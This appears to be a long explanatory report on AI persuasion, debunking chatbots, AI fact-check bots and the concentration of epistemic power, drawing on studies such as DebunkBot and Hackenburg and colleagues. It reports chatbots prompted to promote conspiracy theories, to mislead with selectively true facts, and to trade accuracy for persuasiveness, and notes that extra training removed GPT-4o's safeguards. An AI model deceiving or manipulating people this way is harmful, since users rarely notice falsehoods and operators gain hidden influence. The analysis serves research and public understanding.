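In the third experiment, the researchers added a few sentences to GPT-4o's prompt telling it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

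The instruction did not make the model harmless, because true statements can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot wants people to believe that a company hid deaths in a vaccine trial. It could accurately report that nine people in the trial died and that regulators once fined the company, but leave out that seven of the nine had received the placebo. A fact-checker going sentence by sentence would find nothing false. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy under discussion by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. Similarly, among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4, although its share of false claims was about half as large.

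The bigger weakness is that whoever runs the chatbot controls the instruction. It is in a prompt that users normally don't see, and an operator can delete it as easily as a platform can edit a speech rule. The operator also decides which side the model argues for. Changing the prompt was enough to turn a debunking bot into one that promotes conspiracies.

A safeguard that developers train into the model is harder to remove. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A ministry that rented this model would have trouble using it to spread a conspiracy theory. But the company that trains a model can change it, and so can anyone else with enough access. Extra training had removed nearly all the safeguards from the GPT-4o used in the first experiment. In the fourth experiment, only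 GPT-5.2 resisted most requests to mislead people.

In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), David Rand, one of DebunkBot's creators, says that commercial chatbots mostly give good information but warns that a company could instruct its model not to be entirely accurate or neutral.

### AI against expert persuaders

A persuasive AI would matter less if skilled people could do just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI model tried to persuade a participant of a position on a British policy question. Participants didn't know which they were talking to.

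The researchers gave the human side a good chance by holding a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public and recruiting 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
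| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they included more facts in their messages, but their results did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

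The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information, true or false, and not because it had special insight into people.

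This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where shorter replies worked as well as long ones. But the shorter replies made only a third fewer claims, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in persuasion. Belief in a conspiracy may also depend on a few specific reasons, so once a model has rebutted those, adding more facts may help little. An opinion on a tax or an immigration rule can depend on many considerations, and each new fact may change it a little.

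Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. An operator who rewards a model only for changing minds may therefore end up with a less accurate model, and the people it talks to would not notice.

In another experiment, AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, though, and may be more persuasive face to face.

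### How long the effects last

The effects on policy attitudes had mostly worn off five to ten months after the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

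The original DebunkBot study, by contrast, found no measurable decline after two months. The difference may come from the longer gap or from the kind of belief. Someone who learns why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave has little reason to forget it, but people keep hearing new arguments about tax and immigration. Separating these explanations would require a longer follow-up of DebunkBot's participants.

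A small lasting effect from one conversation could still matter if people have many of them. If one conversation had a lasting effect of 2 points, ten could add 20, or the later ones could add almost nothing because the person had already heard the best arguments. How the effects add up matters a great deal for a chatbot that people use every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

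### Paid volunteers and the wider public

The people in these experiments agreed to take part, were paid, and read long messages from a stranger. In the policy study, they spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation. Some participants still dropped out. In the experiment on the attempted assassination of Trump, 32 people left the debunking group, compared with three in the group that discussed cats and dogs, although the debunking group was only about twice as large.

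Reaching believers is likely to be harder than persuading them. Suppose 100,000 people believe a false story and 2% of them agree to discuss it with a chatbot. If 27% of those 2,000 people end up doubting the story, as in the first DebunkBot experiment, that is 540 people, or about 0.5% of all the believers. Doubling the number who agree to talk would help as much as doubling the chatbot's success rate, and may be easier.

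*Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on X that showed advertisements to 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements encouraged them to follow a health institution or a health influencer. One advertisement drew significantly more clicks than the others, but the campaign did not change whom people followed. The study didn't offer a conversation with an AI, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to reach people than of how they would respond once they started talking.

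Attackers face the same difficulty, which is one reason to doubt that persuasive AI will quickly transform influence operations. But the companies that run popular chatbots don't have to recruit people, because hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics.

So far, these chatbots seem to resist much foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Two months later, Gemini and Copilot repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, which suggests that chatbots are less reliable in the first hours of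 a story, before anyone has published a rebuttal.

### AI corrections on live platforms

On social media, a bot can reply in public, so people who would never start a debunking conversation may read its reply. Rand told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that the DebunkBot team had built bots for Bluesky, a social network similar to X, that assess a post when somebody tags the bot. Versions for X and Facebook were on the way.

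Field studies of such replies have mostly measured their accuracy and people's reactions to them. There is much less evidence on whether they change readers' minds. For example, Li and Bakker's test of AI-written notes on X measured ratings of the notes but not readers' beliefs.

People may react less angrily to a correction from a bot. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people made by calling on Grok with 50 that they wrote themselves. Within a day, 72% of the human-written corrections had attracted at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok corrections had. The sample is small, and people may use Grok in different kinds of arguments. Less abuse might encourage more people to correct false claims, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted the corrections.

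The bots' accuracy is less impressive. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied X users' requests for fact-checks from Grok and from the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from posts that are hard to judge. The version of Grok available directly to developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

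Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. If this pattern spreads, each party may rely on a different company's AI to settle what is true.

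## How separate defences add up to concentrated epistemic power

A company whose AI settles factual disputes for millions of people has power over them, even if nearly all of its answers are right. Philosophers were studying this kind of power before chatbots gave companies much of it.

### What epistemic power consists of

In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, Archer, Cawston and colleagues define a person's epistemic power as the ability to influence what other people think, believe and know, and to increase or reduce somebody else's influence. For example, a teacher who praises a student's maths leads the class to trust that student's answers, and a politician who persuades people that a newspaper is "fake news" reduces the influence of its reporting. Almost everybody has some epistemic power, and having it is not wrong in itself. Mamak (2026), in *Disinformation and Superspreaders*,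 argues that people with a lot of it should face criminal liability if they abuse it to spread disinformation.

The operator of a counter-influence system can exercise this power in three ways:

- *Deciding what people see.* Attention is a source of power even without credibility. In 2016 the actor Robert De Niro encouraged American television viewers to watch an anti-vaccination film, which gave its makers an audience they could not have reached themselves. A ranking system does this for every post.
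- *Deciding what counts as established.* A speech rule that contains the correct election date treats the date as settled, and so does a note under a post that gets it wrong.
- *Deciding whom people believe.* If a platform labels an account as part of an influence operation, readers will distrust everything the account posts, including anything true.

The operator usually holds this power, but *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power themselves because they shape information on a huge scale with little human involvement. The argument depends on what the systems do, so it doesn't require them to be conscious. It matters most for a misaligned system, which may be using power that nobody meant to give it.

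### What changes when one operator runs everything

Suppose a rumour spreads that a city's tap water is contaminated, and one company runs every defence on the platform where residents discuss it.

1. The detection system finds 30,000 people talking about the water and identifies the 200 accounts that influence them most.
2. The ranking system moves those accounts' posts down and the water company's statement up.
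3. The enforcement system removes posts that repeat the claim, including some with photographs of brown water.
4. The platform's chatbot tells anyone who asks that the water is safe, and answers their particular worries.
5. The detection system reads what people post next, which shows the company whom it has not yet convinced and which explanations worked best.

These five steps could stop a panic within hours if the water is safe. They would also hide real contamination from the people drinking it.

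The functions strengthen each other because each removes a limit on the others. A debunking chatbot's main limit is reach. In the earlier example, only 2% of 100,000 believers agreed to talk to one, and 540 of those came to doubt the story. If the company used its detection system to find the believers and its ranking system to put the chatbot at the top of their feeds, perhaps 20% would talk to it, and the same success rate would produce 5,400 doubters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so the size of the audience can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive the message is.

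Enforcement can also protect a false belief that a chatbot has planted. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, promptly correcting people undid that kind of damage, but a company that controlled both the chatbot and the feed could keep most people from ever seeing a correction.

Separate operators can also contradict each other. If one company's detector mistakes a protest for a foreign influence operation, another company's chatbot may still describe the protest accurately. If the same company runs both, the chatbot may treat the detector's result as evidence and repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

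Nobody has tested this combination, so the size of its effect is a guess. X comes closest to having all the parts, since it enforces rules, ranks the feed, writes most of the notes users see and runs a chatbot that people ask to check claims. There is no public evidence that X coordinates these functions to change a particular belief. People also hear things from friends, television and other platforms, and the effects of single conversations on policy attitudes mostly fade within a year. But an operator with all four functions could repeat its message for as long as people used the platform.

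### Condorcet's theorem and correlated errors

Such a system might well be right more often than its users. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that helps determine whether that would improve a society's judgement.

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their judgements are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

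Independence is the hard condition to meet. People who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading report, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated".

A simple formula shows how much shared error costs:

*effective voices = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

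Here *n* is the number of people, and the correlation runs from 0, when their errors are independent, to 1, when they all make the same errors. If one person's judgement has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent judgements has variance *v*/*n*. If the judgements are correlated, the variance rises to *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)/*n*. The formula for effective voices gives the number of independent people whose average would have this same variance.

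For 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.1, the formula gives 1,000/100.9, or about 10 effective voices. *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same example and shows that adding people barely helps, because the number of effective voices can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A million people would also count as about ten. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about three-quarters of the time, whereas Condorcet's theorem implies it would almost always be right if their errors were independent.

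A shared defence can make people's errors more correlated even if it works properly, because people who see the same notes and ask the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 people count as about 91 independent voices, and at 0.5 they count as about two. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that reliance on similarly tuned models could narrow the range of ideas people express, even if every individual answer is helpful and harmless.

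Using models from several companies helps only partly, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

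| | Actual panel | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Majority is wrong when all nine agree | 9.1% | about 0.02% |

The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Two models from different companies shared nearly as many mistakes as two from the same company. Panels of human annotators had roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panels. These were mostly 2025 models doing a narrow language task, and errors may be correlated to a different degree for political claims or newer models. Still, when three chatbots agree, their agreement is probably weaker evidence than the people consulting them think.

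A user also can't tell from the answers alone whether a unanimous panel is right, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side 61% of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal among good independent advisers. A platform that hides this disagreement makes a question look more settled without making the answer more reliable.

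### Fewer mistakes that last longer

Anyone who cares about true beliefs still has a good reason to prefer an accurate system to the public's judgment. For example, the public, with its correlated errors, might get 250 of every 1,000 questions wrong, while the system gets only 50 wrong.

However, mistakes may last longer. If people keep arguing, somebody may notice each of the public's 250 mistakes and correct it within a year, for a total of at most 250 years of error. If the system hides its critics and its 50 mistakes each last ten years, the total is 500. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how long mistakes last as well as how many there are. A system that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the public does more harm overall if each one lasts more than five times as long, assuming the mistakes are equally serious.

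*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without becoming equally truthful, people will have less reason to trust any beliefs they reached through argument, even true ones. When Costello and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to lie, it was about as persuasive for conspiracy theories as against them. Someone who finds such a chatbot convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is right, unless they have some other reason to trust it.

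### Mill's objection and the paternalist reply

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, by which he meant that they decide a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. The silenced opinion may be true or partly true. If it is false, people who never hear it may hold the true opinion as a "dead dogma" that they can repeat but not defend. Mill accepted that governments have to act on their best judgement, but thought they were justified in trusting it only if everyone had been free to disprove it.

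Defenders of epistemic paternalism think some silencing is justified. *Science Communication, Paternalism and Spillovers* describes such paternalism as interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, such as truer beliefs or better understanding. Alvin Goldman's classic 1991 example is a judge who keeps hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors who don't hear such evidence are more likely to reach the right verdict. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij added in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) that people are overconfident, so those who most need help with their reasoning are unlikely to accept it voluntarily. Ahlstrom-Vij's defence also requires good evidence that the interference will very probably leave everyone it affects with better beliefs.

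In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why better beliefs are valuable enough to justify interference. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, the paternalist has to defend ordinary paternalism, with its familiar problems. If they are valuable for their own sake, it is hard to see why they should outweigh a person's wish to look into something freely.

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is a good case for the paternalist. A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link, and vaccination rates in England fell to about 80% over the next few years. Large studies found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Wakefield later directed the film that De Niro recommended. By then the evidence against a link was overwhelming, and a platform that ranked the film lower would probably have left its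 users with more accurate beliefs. Mill's best reply is that researchers did many of those studies because the claim was public, so a doctor can now tell a worried parent what they found. If somebody had suppressed the claim in 1998, the doctor might have had little more to offer than an assurance. But the debate also left many children unprotected against measles, and Mill's reply doesn't remove that harm.

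The early advice on how COVID-19 spreads supports Mill. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that the disease was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO eventually did. YouTube's rules during the pandemic prohibited medical claims that contradicted the WHO. A language model that strictly enforced such a rule in spring 2020 would have removed posts that correctly said the disease was airborne, when that information was most useful.

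A paternalist can answer that the evidence against airborne spread was never strong enough to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's condition. That seems true in hindsight, but the officials who made the announcement believed they had the evidence. Officials would have to apply the condition, and they can be overconfident too.

Goldman's judge also has much less power than a platform. The judge rules on one trial, lawyers on both sides know what the jury won't hear, and a higher court can review the decision. Nobody argues the other side before a ranking system moves a post down, and the author may never find out. The courtroom example therefore supports withholding information under strict procedures, but it doesn't by itself support a private system that continuously withholds information from everybody.

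Mill objected to silencing opinions, so his objection largely doesn't apply to notes and debunking conversations, which answer them. But these can cause a similar problem if one side's answers crowd out everyone else's. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna argues that a few AI companies could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of reasons that people draw on when they discuss an issue. This could happen even if the companies meant well and used only sound arguments. People might hear many good arguments for one view and none for the other, even though nobody had banned any. McKenna cites Mill's warning that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even about that side.

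### Why suppliers gain even when access is equal

Giving everyone the same persuasive AI might not solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that power could still move to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will and won't argue for.

In a hypothetical referendum, both campaigns rent the same model at the same price. The supplier lets the model argue for Yes but treats the main argument for No as misinformation, so the No campaign has to hire people to make it. If AI kept the lead of about 5 points it had over elite debaters in the experiments, the supplier would have given Yes that advantage in each conversation, despite the campaigns' equal access. The supplier might be right that the argument is misinformation. GPT-5.2's frequent refusals to promote conspiracy theories are the same kind of decision, and most people would welcome them.

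Users may not notice such decisions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that any organisation with a cheaper or more widely used model could influence its users' attitudes without their realising it. People who buy a partisan newspaper usually know its politics, but many people will choose a chatbot because it is cheap. Wealthy people could therefore fund models as political investments, much as some have bought newspapers.

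There are two good reasons to doubt that suppliers will keep this power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large gains in persuasiveness from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. Companies with the best methods would benefit, but the methods also work for groups with little computing power. The No campaign could train its own model, and so could an extremist group that wanted to avoid a supplier's safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

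The supplier argument is therefore stronger for a combined defence than for persuasion alone. A campaign can switch to another chatbot if one refuses to help, but it can't easily replace the platform that voters use. If the supplier also controls the feed, the No campaign may have an equally persuasive model and still be unable to reach voters.

### The case that defences protect against power

Some people who worry about concentrated power want more of these defences. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a deliberately one-sided forum note, points out that control of information has often played a part in coups and the erosion of democracies. A leader who wants to dismantle checks on power usually needs votes in a referendum or a legislature, and those votes are harder to win if people understand what they would lose. Courts and legislatures also respond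 to public opinion, so they are more likely to resist a power grab that the public recognises as one.

The note adds that some tools would help even if few people used them. Journalists could use AI to search public records, and academics or lawyers could use it to trace where a claim came from. Developers can build such tools without waiting for new laws. The note also concedes that a well-informed public may not be enough if a government is powerful enough to ignore it, or colludes with powerful companies.

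This is a strong argument for helping people understand politics, but it doesn't settle who should run the defences. If courts and legislatures follow public opinion, a company or government that can steer public opinion has some influence over them too. Most of the tools in the note help people investigate for themselves, and they carry much less of this risk than a system that decides what everyone sees and tells them what to conclude.

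Power would not be spread evenly without defences either. Manipulators would face less resistance, and platforms would still choose which posts each user sees. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which cheaper persuasion leads political elites to shape public preferences to their own advantage, often by dividing the public. A defence therefore has to be judged by whose power it reduces as well as whose it increases. A public note under a false post takes some influence from the person who posted it and gives the platform fairly little. A combined system could take much more from manipulators, but it would give that power to a company that already controls the feed.

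## When reducing false belief becomes the target

Anyone running a defence against manipulation needs a way to tell whether it works. An obvious measure is how many people believe false claims, which a company can estimate with a survey and then try to lower. But an estimate that is fairly accurate today can become misleading once a powerful system is trying to lower it.

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure that stands in for a goal is called a proxy.

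### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing the highest score also tends to select for good luck. Suppose a company tests 100 debunking messages and keeps the one that lowered false belief most. The average message lowered it by 4 points and the winner by 14. If luck accounts for half of the variation in the messages' scores, the best guess is that the winner's real effect is 9 points. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is usually mild, since the company has still found a good message and a statistician can correct the estimate. It gets worse if the measure is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough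 compared with huge real effects, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A political forum with few flagged posts is probably having a more honest discussion than one with many. But on a forum with no flagged posts at all, people may be too frightened to discuss politics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this variant is harder to anticipate, because the change can be sudden.

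Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign. For example, careful volunteers may cite more sources in the notes they write under misleading posts. If a company rewards an AI note writer for the number of sources it cites, its notes will cite more sources without being more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which good answers tend to be long, so training produces longer answers that are no better.

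Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a well-known story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. If a platform paid note writers for each successful correction, some might use other accounts to post false claims that were easy to correct.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the damage depends on how hard somebody optimises the proxy, which is why they think Goodhart's law matters so much for AI. A system that adjusts millions of feeds and conversations to lower the measured rate of false belief puts far more pressure on that measure than a committee that reads a survey once a year.

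### Believing less and judging better

The goal of a defence is for people to believe true claims and doubt false ones, and to do so without help when they first see a claim. This is hard to measure, so a platform is likely to track flagged posts, note ratings or false beliefs in surveys. The number of flagged posts can fall because users have learned to misspell the words that trigger a flag, and note ratings show what raters like. A survey of false beliefs seems closest to the goal, but it doesn't measure whether people believe true claims.

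Suppose people rate how far they believe various claims from 0 to 100, and a company tries two programmes.

| | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Programme A | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Programme B | 32 | 70 | 38 |

Discernment is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. Programme B improves discernment and programme A reduces it, but a company that looked only at false belief would choose A, because A cuts false belief by 15 points and B by only 8. A makes people doubt everything, and their belief in true claims falls even more than their belief in false ones.

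The harm from Programme A is larger than the fall in discernment suggests, because most of what people read is true. Imagine a reader for whom 95 of every 100 claims are true. If we measure error as the distance from a perfect rating, which is 100 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reader's average error starts at 30.5 points. Programme A raises it to 48.8. Programme B lowers it only to 30.1, because it changes the reader's mind about only the five false claims.

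Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, make the same point with real data. They pooled 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people were good at telling true news from false, but doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. They conclude that there may be more to gain from helping people accept reliable news than from making them more suspicious. Fact-checkers had already debunked most of the false stories in these papers, so people may be more gullible about fresh rumours.

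### Do real interventions work like programme A?

Some efforts to reduce false belief also make people more sceptical, at least for a while. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested six interventions in 2022 on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated a mixture of true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting fake or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation.

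In the United States, five of the six interventions lowered belief in false claims, and four lowered belief in true ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. In Poland, coverage that warned about misinformation without explaining how rare it is made discernment worse. No intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The fact-checks therefore worked somewhat like programme B in one country, while the other interventions had downsides and no clear benefit to discernment. All the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. That limits the harm from a single warning, but a platform might display warnings every day, and this experiment can't show whether the doubt would build up.

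Even discernment can mislead, because it can rise when people have only become more reluctant to accept claims in general. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) explains that someone may accept a false claim either because they can't tell it from a true one or because they tend to accept claims in general. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two causes.

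In a simple model, a person accepts any claim that seems plausible enough to pass their own bar. True claims tend to seem more plausible than false ones, but the two groups overlap. With a low bar, the person might accept 93% of true claims and 69% of false ones. With a higher bar, they might accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 24 points to 38, but the person is no better at telling true from false. (These figures assume that the plausibility of true and false claims follows two bell curves, one standard deviation apart.) If the person raised the bar until they accepted only 1% of false claims, they would also reject about 91% of true ones.

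The psychologist Philip Higham and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC, which researchers also use for campaign detectors. Here it is the chance that a person finds a random true claim more plausible than a random false one. In the example it is about 76%, no matter how plausible a claim must seem before the person accepts it.

This measure has changed the debate about Bad News, an online game that more than a million people have played. The game aims to "inoculate" players against misinformation by exposing them to a weak dose of it. Players spread invented misinformation and so learn manipulators' tricks, such as impersonation and emotional language. In early studies, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, which looked like success.

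According to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), researchers re-analysed those studies using signal detection and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling which ones were. In one of the exceptions, the true headlines were so well known that players had almost always believed them before the game, so their belief had little room to change.

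The other exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which found a clear improvement. But everybody in that study saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared, and this time players didn't become more sceptical either.

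Supporters of inoculation can answer with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell true from false. It covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people, much more data than Seabrooke and colleagues had. However, Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the experiments as the supporters' own, and Sander van der Linden, one of the meta-analysis team, co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), mostly supports their view, and adds that some of the extra scepticism may come from the studies' design, for example if a test contains more false items than true ones.

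Researchers still don't know whether inoculation works, and a study that reports only a fall in false belief can't show whether it does. Some training does improve people's ability to tell true from false. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025) compared specific advice on recognising AI-made images with general tips and with no tips. Converted to the AUC scale, the typical score was about 57% without tips and 61% with specific ones, a real but small gain. General tips made no significant difference.

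### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

A company could also reward a debunking chatbot for how many minds it changes. The best evidence on what this would do comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In the study, 19 language models talked with nearly 77,000 people and argued for positions on 707 British political issues. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims for accuracy. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

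| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The system in the first row comes closest to optimising a proxy. It used two models, neither of which was told to lie. At each turn, the first drafted at least 12 replies, and the second, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most.

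Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of the way these models persuade. They are most convincing when they make many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, the number of claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model that needs 25 claims for one side of an argument probably runs out of accurate ones. When another model was told to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

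The researchers estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. The average shift in attitudes would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9, the average number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share of those claims from 16% to about 30%. A conversation would then contain six or seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one. If the conversation was meant to correct a single false belief, a survey question about that belief would show a success but would not measure the effect of everything else the person had been told.

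This trade-off doesn't always occur, since the method in the third row of the table improved accuracy with no loss of persuasion. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. They were also arguing about policy, where a model assigned to a weak position may have few good facts. The trade-off may be smaller for a chatbot arguing for the truth, since an instruction to be accurate barely weakened GPT-4o's debunking of conspiracy theories. But a company would have to decide to reward accuracy as well as persuasion, because users can't be relied on to notice when accuracy falls.

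### Accuracy with the AI and without it

A defence can also make people more accurate while they use it without making them better at judging alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 adults through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four illustrated headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new headlines on their own.

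With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But by week four, people's accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. They recognised real news as well as before, and almost all the decline came from failing to spot fakes.

The result is worrying, but it is weak evidence that the AI made people worse at judging headlines. The sample is small, since 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The researchers describe no comparison group that judged headlines for a month without AI, so the participants may just have become bored. People also did the unaided test at the end of a 40-minute session, and the researchers accept that tiredness could explain part of the drop. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants talked to the chatbot that day, had fallen by only 6.8 points by week four,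 which could be chance.

The study supports the more modest conclusion that a month of correct answers did not measurably improve people's ability to find answers themselves. This was true even with an unusually reliable assistant, since the researchers had removed the six headlines, out of 55, that the system got wrong. The finding is compatible with DebunkBot's lasting effects, since a person can stop believing one conspiracy theory and still be no better at judging the next rumour.

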